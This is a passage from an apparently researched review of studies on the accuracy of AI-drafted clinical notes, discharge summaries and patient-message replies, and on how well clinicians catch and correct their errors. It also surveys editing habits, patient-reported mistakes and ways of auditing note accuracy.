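Fox's census included no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace. Studies that make this comparison have conflicting results.

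The largest study favors AI. Researchers at Imperial College London used records from 1,294 real hospital stays. For about half, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drafted a discharge summary from the patient's record. For the rest, the researchers used the clinician's original summary. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries judged them without knowing which ones AI had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians', and rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy and completeness.

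Doctors approved some AI summaries that were potentially harmful. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. If the doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries, they withheld approval from only 8%, so at least 18% must have been both acceptable with minor changes and potentially harmful at that level. A minor change might remove the danger, but only if the doctor who signs the summary finds the error.

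Half of the patients stayed three days or less, which left little time for copied errors to build up in their notes. Yesil also points out that the results may not apply to complex stays of several weeks.

Results were less favorable at a Dutch hospital, where Mehri and colleagues compared AI and physician summaries of the same 292 stays. Blinded reviewers found them similarly correct, but the AI summaries were less complete and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two for 100 stays in San Francisco. Its 22 blinded reviewers, all senior doctors, rated overall quality about equal, although the AI narratives contained more errors.

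The most critical comparison of ambient scribes with clinicians comes from a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy and described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Eleven AI products and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on a modified PDQI-9, a scale for the quality of clinical notes. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the AI notes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

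NEJM Clinician reports that two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks. According to The Hospitalist, the scribes had particular trouble with the noise and the masks. Average scores across the five cases may therefore understate how well scribes do in a quiet office.

The studies probably disagree partly because they compared AI drafts with different kinds of human writing. Reddy's clinicians wrote for a study, from a recording, with no patients waiting. Imperial's summaries came from ordinary hospital work, and the doctors who wrote them may have been rushed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, also used notes from ordinary practice. Its 18 AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes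 scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

A vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, also found AI notes less accurate than physicians' notes. Raters reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The physicians may have documented things that never happened, which Weiner's secretly recorded visits showed doctors sometimes do. But they may also have included true facts they knew from earlier visits, which a rater with only the recording would mistake for hallucinations.

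## Do clinicians catch errors in AI drafts when the errors are known?

To measure how often clinicians catch errors, researchers need to identify the errors in a draft independently of the clinician who reviewed it. They can plant errors, or have someone else find errors in the original drafts and check which ones remain in the signed versions. The few studies of AI drafts that have done either are small. Clinicians caught between about a quarter and more than four fifths of the errors in these studies, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of error.

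### Four flawed replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. The physicians worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. They could edit each reply before "sending" it to the fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

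| Error in the draft | What a reviewer needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Close reading and familiarity with the drug |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| Failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Recognition of the warning signs |
| A generic reply about stomach viruses, although a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | Recognition of the warning signs |

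Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach virus, but a child who has it needs emergency treatment.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis error. Only one physician fixed all four drafts.

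Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each flawed reply unchanged, so at least 11 edited it. No more than seven fixed the error, so at least four edited each reply but left the mistake in. Using the edit rate to measure successful review would have given a figure of 55% to 65%, nearly twice the catch rate.

After the task, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. A physician who had noticed no errors had little reason to disagree, and 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the four errors. The survey suggests that clinicians' confidence in a tool is poor evidence of how well they review its drafts.

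Biro's team suggested that automation bias and fatigue from heavy workloads may have contributed to the missed errors, and that plausible drafts may have kept physicians from considering other diagnoses. If a draft attributes a child's vomiting to a virus, for example, the physician may focus on wording the advice and not consider diabetes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every physician saw the same drafts under the same conditions.

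The results don't support the prediction that reviewers miss omissions more often than visible mistakes. Fox and colleagues, who compared their software checkers with human reviewers, note that Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. But Biro's study included only four errors, so the comparison depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Outdated vaccine guidance, for example, is a visible mistake, but only a reader who knows that the guidance has changed can recognize it.

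### Errors in drafts for real patients

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October, reports a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department. The trial tracked mistakes that a model had made in drafts about real patients, so the researchers did not have to choose the errors themselves. They assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates for one group, and a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts for a clinician to review for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

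The catch rate differed sharply between two kinds of error:

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Fixed before signing | Catch rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% | 61 to 93% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% | 13 to 48% |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But they assume that each error was an independent test. If a few drafts or clinicians accounted for many of the errors, the real uncertainty is greater.

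An invented example shows why a wrongly expanded abbreviation might be hard to notice. Emergency doctors often write "OE" for "on examination," but it can also stand for otitis externa, an infection of the ear canal. If a model expands it to the second meaning, the draft will contain a common childhood diagnosis, correctly spelled, in a document where a diagnosis belongs. The reader will no longer see the abbreviation that made the meaning uncertain. An unsupported addition, such as a test the child never had, is more likely to conflict with what the doctor remembers.

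This is the best evidence so far for the second prediction's claim about plausible errors. It can't test the claim about omissions, because Yesil gives no catch rate for missing information.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but fixed only 24 of the 44 errors (55%). The other 20 stayed in the signed documents. If each was in a different document, about a third of the signed AI-assisted documents contained one of these errors.

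However, none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians, with or without AI, was rated seriously consequential. Most of the remaining errors apparently would not lead a later doctor to make a dangerous decision. Families in the two groups also understood the discharge information about equally well. These results are reassuring about common harm, but 117 records are too few to rule out rare harm. When a study finds no events, the upper end of the 95% interval for the event rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which here is 2.6% for all the records and about 5% for those with AI drafts.

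### Reviewing a draft with the source at hand

A Korean study of emergency discharge notes also found that doctors usually remove an obvious invention. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues asked six emergency physicians to write notes for 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, to edit AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers separately audited the 50 drafts and found one invention and six omissions.

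The draft falsely recorded that a splint and a dressing had been applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error. The one who left it in was the least experienced. This fits the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that wrong AI advice misled inexperienced radiologists most often, but one physician and one error can't establish a pattern. Each physician had also recently read the patient's record and written a note about the same visit, so they were better prepared to catch the error than a doctor who sees a draft for the first time.

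Song and colleagues did not check whether the six omissions remained in the edited drafts. Instead, they looked at the notes the physicians had written themselves and found that 21 of 36 left out the same item. They conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant. The result also suggests a limit of review, because a doctor who wouldn't have thought to write something down is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

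*CARE* (2026), which introduces software that flags possible errors in AI summaries, shows how often clinicians catch omissions. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays, with the source text available. They highlighted important sentences in the source that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. They did 38 of the 75 reviews without the software's flags.

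In those 38 reviews, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions (95% interval 41 to 60%) and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences. The three clinicians differed widely, finding 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Omissions were again no harder to catch than false statements, but the clinicians had instructions to look for omissions, which a doctor signing a note usually does not have. They also spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review.

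These figures depend on a language model's list of important missing facts. The clinicians highlighted an average of 33 sentences per review, and only about 15% were on that list. Either the clinicians marked far too much, or the model's list left out gaps that mattered to them. All three clinicians also co-authored the paper.

Clinicians did not always fix highlighted omissions. A model's recheck of 70 of the edited summaries showed that editing had lowered the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, whether or not the clinicians had seen flags. A study that asks reviewers to point out errors could therefore overestimate how many they would correct in a signed note.

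Fox and colleagues found that error detection rates in other published work ranged from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and whether the reader had the source document. Biro's physicians were near the bottom of that range, and Fox and colleagues point out that these physicians worked without the source. That may explain some of their mistakes, but probably not the missed ketoacidosis, since the warning signs were presumably in the patient's message.

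### Does editing make the draft better?

Another way to judge review is to rate the draft before and after a clinician edits it. The rating can rise because the clinician improved the wording or fall because the clinician cut a useful detail, so the change doesn't show what share of errors the clinician caught. But it does reflect any damage from editing, which a catch rate leaves out.

Song's team had three other emergency physicians rate the notes without knowing which ones AI had drafted. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, used a similar approach in Kyoto. They randomly assigned ophthalmology doctors to write discharge documents for six simulated patients either from scratch or by editing AI drafts, and 17 completed the task. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about the effect of editing:

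| Average rating | Written by a doctor | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Korea: correctness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Korea: conciseness (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Kyoto: discharge summary, overall (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto: discharge referral, overall (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

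In the Korean study, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The physicians may have cut details that the raters wanted to keep. But the drop is weak evidence that editing did harm, because each rater had seen the same 50 drafts six times, and the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant when Song's team used only the first rating of each case. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness (an intraclass correlation of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is safer to conclude that editing did not make these drafts measurably more accurate.

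Raters found the edited drafts more useful when emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, but they preferred the unedited drafts when other specialists had been involved.

Draft quality could be one reason the Kyoto results were different. The Korean team had trained its model on 592 of the hospital's own cases, and its drafts were already better than the physicians' notes in every respect except conciseness. The Kyoto system used a small model, chosen partly for speed, and its drafts were worse than the doctors' own documents, so editors had more to fix.

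The Kyoto doctors also took much longer than the Korean physicians. They spent more than six minutes on each AI-assisted discharge summary, as estimated from the trial's statistical model. That was about a minute less than doctors who wrote their own, but the difference could be due to chance. The Korean physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each edited note, down from 69.5 seconds when writing from scratch. The documents were different, so the times are not directly comparable, but half a minute leaves little time to check a note against the record. For five of the six Korean physicians, the edited note was closer in wording to the AI draft than to the note they had written themselves.

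The Kyoto results have weaknesses too. A single specialist rated all the documents for each patient, and two of the five raters had written the simulated records. The hospital had also developed the drafting tool with a software company.

Edited drafts scored higher than documents written from scratch in both studies, although the difference for the Kyoto discharge summaries was not significant in the main analysis. If a draft contains fewer errors than the doctor would have made, the signed version can be more accurate than one written from scratch, even when the doctor catches few of the draft's errors.

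Editing can introduce errors as well. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. If a doctor reviews a draft, asks the model for one change and sends the result without rereading it, nobody has checked the new draft.

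### How far do the results apply?

The samples are too small to give a precise catch rate. Five of the 20 physicians in Biro's study caught the ketoacidosis error, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 47%. Testing more physicians would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't show how well they catch other kinds of error.

The number of serious errors that get through in daily practice could depend heavily on the kind of error. Taylor's physicians judged that 5.3% of their ambient scribe's drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If a doctor signs 20 such notes a day and catches one third of these errors, the catch rate in Biro's experiment, about seven notes with a serious error will get through every ten working days. If the doctor catches 82%, the rate for unsupported additions in the pediatric trial, about two will. Neither catch rate comes from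 scribe notes, so the real number could be outside this range.

Some of the studies were more artificial than others. Biro's physicians were replying to invented patients, and a mistake had no consequences. They might have been more careful with patients they knew, or less careful in a real inbox between appointments. The pediatric trial is less open to this objection because its clinicians were responsible for real children and the errors came from the model, not from researchers. They still left most of the wrong abbreviation expansions uncorrected.

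Biro's drafts were flawed in four of 18 cases (22%), which is not unusually high, although critics could also object that planted-error experiments contain more errors than clinicians meet in practice. Fox and colleagues found a verified error in 31.3% of scribe notes, and the pediatric trial found 44 errors of just two kinds in 58 drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in AI replies to 1,570 real messages, and its totals come to about 0.65 errors per draft.

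Serious errors are probably rarer in practice than in Biro's experiment, where two of the 18 drafts overlooked a possible emergency. That rarity would be a reason to expect clinicians to catch a smaller share of them. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and a clinician who sees a dangerous draft once a month has even less reason to expect one.

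Clinicians can also protect patients by discarding a bad draft and writing their own reply, which a catch rate based on edits may miss. In the *Guardrails* data, the 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. This suggests that they filter out many of the worst drafts, although they may have discarded some for their tone or because they wanted to phone the patient.

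The filter may work less well for subtle clinical errors. A few kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failure to escalate care (by 1.1 percentage points), incorrect guidelines (0.9) and missing instructions about when to seek help (0.4). These resemble the errors that the physicians in Biro's study missed. But clinicians used only 132 drafts, so a difference of 1.1 points amounts to one or two messages and is weak evidence at best.

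The biggest gap is that none of these studies tested clinicians on the same errors in text pasted from an earlier note, so they can't show whether clinicians check AI drafts more or less carefully than copied text. There is also no measured catch rate for copied text to compare their results with.

Biro's experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without a draft. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have given the same advice about stomach viruses on their own, in which case the draft didn't cause their mistake. Lyell's prescribing experiment could measure the harm from wrong alerts only because it included that kind of baseline. The pediatric trial comes closer to a useful comparison because its other group used templates, but Yesil reports catch rates only for the AI drafts.

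## What do clinicians do with AI drafts in routine use?

In routine use, nobody has marked the errors in a draft beforehand. Researchers can record whether clinicians used the draft, how much they changed before signing, and how long the note stayed open. These measures describe habits better than accuracy, because a clinician can rewrite half a note and still leave a dangerous error in it.

### Why clinicians edit scribe notes

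Clinicians edit most scribe notes before signing them. In Taylor's pilot, physicians left about 15% of notes unedited. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier analysis by the same group from the University of California, Irvine, where outpatient clinicians use a commercial scribe called Abridge. Clinicians there also edited most notes, with the heaviest changes in the assessment and plan, and the signed notes were modestly shorter than the drafts.

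The plan is a sensible place to concentrate, since it held 86% of the errors that Grattan and colleagues found in copied text. But it also contains the doctor's reasoning, much of which goes unsaid during a visit. Heavy edits to the plan could therefore mean that the draft was wrong, or only that the doctor had more to add.

For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined the edits from 200 encounters. Clinicians mostly changed clinical facts: orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and descriptions of diagnoses (25.9%). They changed terminology (11.6%) and language style (7.2%) less often. The categories overlap. In many cases, clinicians added detail that their specialty expects, so even a factual edit isn't always a correction.

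To learn the reasons, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians in early 2026, half in primary care and half in other specialties.

| Reason for editing | Primary care (of 15) | Other specialties (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors of fact, transcription or speaker | 11 | 6 |
| Add missing or specialty-specific detail | 12 | 13 |
| Meet billing and legal needs, and state the right degree of certainty | 12 | 13 |
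| Make the note more professional and quicker to read | 13 | 13 |

Fewer clinicians cited correcting errors than any other reason for editing, though 17 of the 30 did. The table counts clinicians, not edits, so error correction could still account for a large share of the changes. The interviewers also showed every clinician examples of common edits and asked about the reasons for them, which may have prompted some of the answers.

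Some of the errors they described were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about them. Several clinicians said that the scribe recorded tentative diagnoses as confirmed. This could happen when a doctor ordered tests without saying that they were meant to confirm the diagnosis.

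Clinicians also reported noting that a patient had denied a symptom when the draft left this out. So they catch some omissions, at least when they remember asking the question. Interviews can't show how many they miss, because clinicians can only report the omissions they noticed.

Other edits had little to do with whether the draft was true. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, to be protected in case it turned up later. A neurosurgeon made sure the history recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require it before they approve an operation. An edit rate counts these changes the same as the removal of the spouse's transplant from a draft.

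Some clinicians have changed how they talk so that the scribe produces a better draft. They describe a rash aloud when the patient points to it, or narrate an examination as they perform it. This should reduce omissions of visible things that nobody mentions. One clinician also speaks standard phrases such as "lungs are clear" for the scribe to record. A doctor who did that out of habit, without listening carefully to the lungs, would create the same unsupported sentence as a template default, and the recording would appear to confirm it.

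Most interviewees came from a list of clinicians who had used the scribe in more than 50 encounters, so people who tried it and gave up were underrepresented. Two interviewees co-authored the study.

### Copied text, typing and note length

Clinicians who have a draft note based on today's conversation have less need to paste in yesterday's note. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, tested this in 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. Between May 2024 and June 2025, 166 of the 329 clinicians used an ambient scribe for some of their notes. After adjusting for patients' age, urgency, means of arrival and destination, the researchers estimated that 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained text carried forward from earlier documents, compared with 18.3% of conventional notes.

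Both figures are shares of notes, not of the text in them. A scribe might make less difference on a hospital ward, where much of the daily note is about results and plans that nobody discusses at the bedside.

The clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and those who used it did so for a median of 16% of their notes. If they tended to avoid it for patients with long histories, whose notes contain the most pasted text, the AI-assisted notes would have contained less copied text even if the scribe had no effect on copying. The analysis adjusted for the urgency of the case but not for the length of the patient's existing record.

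Most importantly, Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether either kind of note was accurate, and they acknowledge that they did not assess omissions, invented content or internal contradictions. Less copying should mean fewer outdated statements, but an AI scribe introduces its own errors, so a drop in copying alone does not show that the record has improved.

Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters (roughly 120 words) in each AI-assisted note. This fits the prediction that clinicians' own text will shrink, but properly testing it requires knowing whether the amount keeps falling over months of use. About a year after the rollout, 77% of the clinicians who were still active users used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. That follow-up didn't measure how much of each draft they changed, so it doesn't show whether their editing declined.

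The time clinicians spent editing does not suggest that they signed AI drafts at a glance. Among 164 clinicians who wrote both kinds of note, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 for conventional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For conventional notes, the timer left out the initial typing or dictation, so the comparison is between revising a machine's draft and revising one's own. But the timer ran whenever the note was open and the clinician was active, so its totals don't separate time spent checking a dose from time spent rearranging a paragraph.

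There is less evidence on length. The Irvine notes became somewhat shorter between draft and signature, and several interviewees complained that the drafts were wordy and repetitive. Neither finding shows whether the signed notes are longer or shorter than the ones these clinicians would have written themselves.

### Drafted messages that nobody sends

Clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, using the EHR's log of their actions. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Changes to the model's instructions raised that share from 12% to 20%.

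The 19.4% could be a share of all drafts or only of drafts for messages that staff answered. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer. Under the first reading, staff used nearly every draft they could have used, and under the second, they used about 4% of all drafts. The study describes use as low, which fits the second reading much better.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates of use in three other deployments, all with versions of GPT-4: 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In one of them, use later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians by then, so the rise may have come from the new users. Clinicians in that deployment sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Drafts from current models may be more useful than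 those from these early tools.

Low use can mean that clinicians carefully reject bad drafts, that the drafts are poor, or both. It can also mean that clinicians ignore good drafts without reading them. Two invented clinics show how little the number reveals:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 100 | 100 |
| Drafts with a serious flaw | 75 | 15 |
| Drafts used | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed drafts among those used | 1 | 3 |

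At Clinic A, 75 of 100 drafts are flawed, but careful staff use only one of those, along with 19 of the 25 sound ones. Clinic B's staff use one in five drafts without regard to quality, and 15% of its drafts are flawed, so 15% of the ones they use are too. Both clinics report 20% use, but Clinic A sends fewer errors to patients despite its worse drafts. To tell the clinics apart, someone has to judge the quality of both the used and the unused drafts.

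In the *Guardrails* data on portal messages, used drafts contained fewer errors than discarded ones, which suggests that clinicians do select for accuracy to some extent. Taste also matters. In the New York study, physicians favored shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, and these preferences have little to do with accuracy.

There is also evidence that the drafts are often a poor fit. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which paid clinicians wrote replies to 300 real patient messages without the usual time pressure. The researchers then used software to estimate how much of a model's draft a clinician would have to delete, and how much they would have to add, to get the same reply. For three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, only 7% of the draft matched the clinician's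 reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician had written. By this measure, a clinician would delete nearly all of the draft and still have to write about three quarters of the reply.

The match was much closer when the researchers compared broad themes, such as reassurance or planning, rather than specific content. The models were especially weak at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news release about the work, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The model's draft discussed adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could need to replace such a draft even if nothing in it was false.

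However, nobody edited a draft in this study, and its method probably overstates how much editing clinicians would do. It assumes they would turn each draft into the reply they would have written from scratch, but they may accept a different one. In the earlier study of reply lengths, clinicians who started from a draft sent replies nearly as long as the draft, so they evidently kept much that they would not have written themselves.

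Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to change 75%, he says, they may spend more time and energy than if they wrote the message themselves. The team has not yet measured editing time. In one of the deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading messages, saved no time on replying, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time is consistent with physicians looking at the drafts. The New York staff answered messages 6.76% faster but needed slightly more steps.

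### Discharge summaries at Stanford

Doctors used a larger share of drafts in a pilot at a 24-bed hospital unit staffed by Stanford physicians. From August to October 2025, a model wrote a new summary of every patient's stay each night and emailed it to the doctor in the morning. The 11 physicians could ignore the summaries. They used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

The physicians gave feedback on 100 of the summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, that draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated infection.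 Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk.

Of the 100 summaries with feedback, physicians had used 88. The other 12 came from the 165 they had not used. Physicians may have rejected those 165 because the summaries were inaccurate, or because they had already written their own by the time the email arrived. Only 7% of the unused summaries had feedback, which is too little to tell which reason applied. The harm ratings may also be too favorable, since physicians are more likely to use a draft that looks sound.

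The physicians thought they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary, but according to the EHR's logs they saved three minutes at most. Stanford's researchers suggest that revising felt like less effort than writing. Other surveys in which clinicians estimate their own time or care may be unreliable too.

April Liang, one of the physicians involved, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anemia, which had little to do with the admission but mattered to the family doctor. Signers who know a patient least benefit most from a draft but are also least able to check it from memory. Liang could look up the anemia in the laboratory results, but she could not have remembered an examination done a week before she met the patient.

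### What clinicians say they check

Few studies ask clinicians how much of an AI draft they read. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and an affiliated university. Of these, 56 used a language model for documentation at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries. Only about one in five staff knew of any institutional guidance on such tools.

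The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before entering them in the record. Nearly two thirds (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected.

Users who placed more trust in the tools' accuracy checked a smaller share of outputs (rank correlation −0.31). Squaring this correlation suggests that trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in users' checking ranks. People who had come across a clinically relevant error reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Finding an error may have made them more careful. But people who check more drafts also have more chances to find an error, and people who check few may keep trusting the tool because they never see its mistakes.

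Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that incomplete checking is not necessarily careless. An experienced user might read a medication list word by word and skim a translated greeting. The survey also had no question about whether the unchecked outputs entered the record unchanged. But respondents were reporting their own diligence, which people are more likely to overstate than understate.

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners in Britain, 141 of whom used an ambient scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all their drafts, and 16% said they corrected no more than one in ten.

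Many doctors evidently change drafts in which they have found no error, as the Irvine clinicians also described. The 16% who correct few drafts may have simple consultations and good recordings, or they may not be looking closely. The survey relied on the doctors to find the errors, so a doctor who overlooks most of them would report a low error rate and few corrections.

About half of the users considered the scribe's errors minor or insignificant, while 14% considered them significant to critical. More than half (55%) rated its notes as better than standard documentation. The notes still need considerable checking. Nearly two thirds of these doctors saw at least 26 patients a day, and a doctor who used the scribe for 26 consultations and found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes would have three to eight notes to correct each day. Users also reported more errors in the kinds of consultation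 where checking takes longest. Of all users, 38% said the scribe made more mistakes when several people were in the room, and 35% said it did so when the patient had a complex history.

### Errors that reach patients

Patients sometimes find errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July by England's official patient watchdog, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from the public. This happened in several of the stories. One patient, who worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but was told it was a typo.

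The findings reached the national press at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, relays further cases from the Guardian's coverage. One test result read "null demyelination," meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null," which reversed the result. Another summary recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

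These cases resemble the errors that clinicians often missed in the experiments, since each would read smoothly to someone who had forgotten the details. But we can't estimate an error rate from the 44 stories, because people chose to send them in, and many may have done so because something went wrong. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Patients also found mistakes long before scribes arrived, including about a fifth of those in Bell's American survey.

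Patients can help check facts about their own lives, but only if they read the record and know what to look for. Nearly 90% of the people in the poll who had attended an appointment in the past year were not aware that a scribe had been used. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but a patient who doesn't know that software drafted a letter has less reason to suspect that a word is missing. In the same poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

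## How can note accuracy and the quality of review be measured?

A hospital can't tell how well its clinicians review drafts from the accuracy of signed notes alone. A signed note may be accurate because a clinician corrected a bad draft, or because the draft was right to begin with. An auditor can measure accuracy by comparing signed notes with a reference standard, but measuring review also requires the unedited drafts.

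### What to check a note against

Each of the main reference standards reveals some errors and misses others:

| Reference standard | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, medication records and test results | Wrong drugs, outdated plans, missing results | Invented symptoms and examinations |
| Recording of the visit | Invented, altered or missing parts of the conversation | Findings nobody said aloud, facts from earlier visits |
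| Actor playing a patient, with a recording | The same, plus facts the doctor never asked about | Errors that build up in a long record |
| The patient | Wrong personal history, examinations that never took place | Technical details, notes the patient never reads |
| A second clinician | Implausible diagnoses, unsafe plans | Plausible falsehoods, unless the clinician also has another source |

Auditors can easily check notes against chart data because the hospital already has them. But if they count earlier notes as part of the chart, a copied error will match the note it came from and pass as correct. Orders and medication records are safer to check against because they come from a separate process, although none of them could show that "lungs clear" was wrong in the hypothetical pneumonia case.

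Auditors who check a note against a transcript of the recorded visit can't tell whether the doctor invented an unmentioned finding or observed it without saying so. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, nearly half the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not find in the transcripts. The researchers suspected that templates were the source, but doctors may have made some of those observations without mentioning them aloud.

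When actors pose as patients, as in Weiner's concealed recordings, researchers know the right answers in advance. But an actor who arrives as a new patient has no old notes to copy, which limits this method for studying copied text. Real patients know their own histories, and sometimes only they can correct a fact that both the chart and the doctor have wrong.

Clinicians often disagree about what is an error, so asking a second clinician may not settle whether a note is accurate. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

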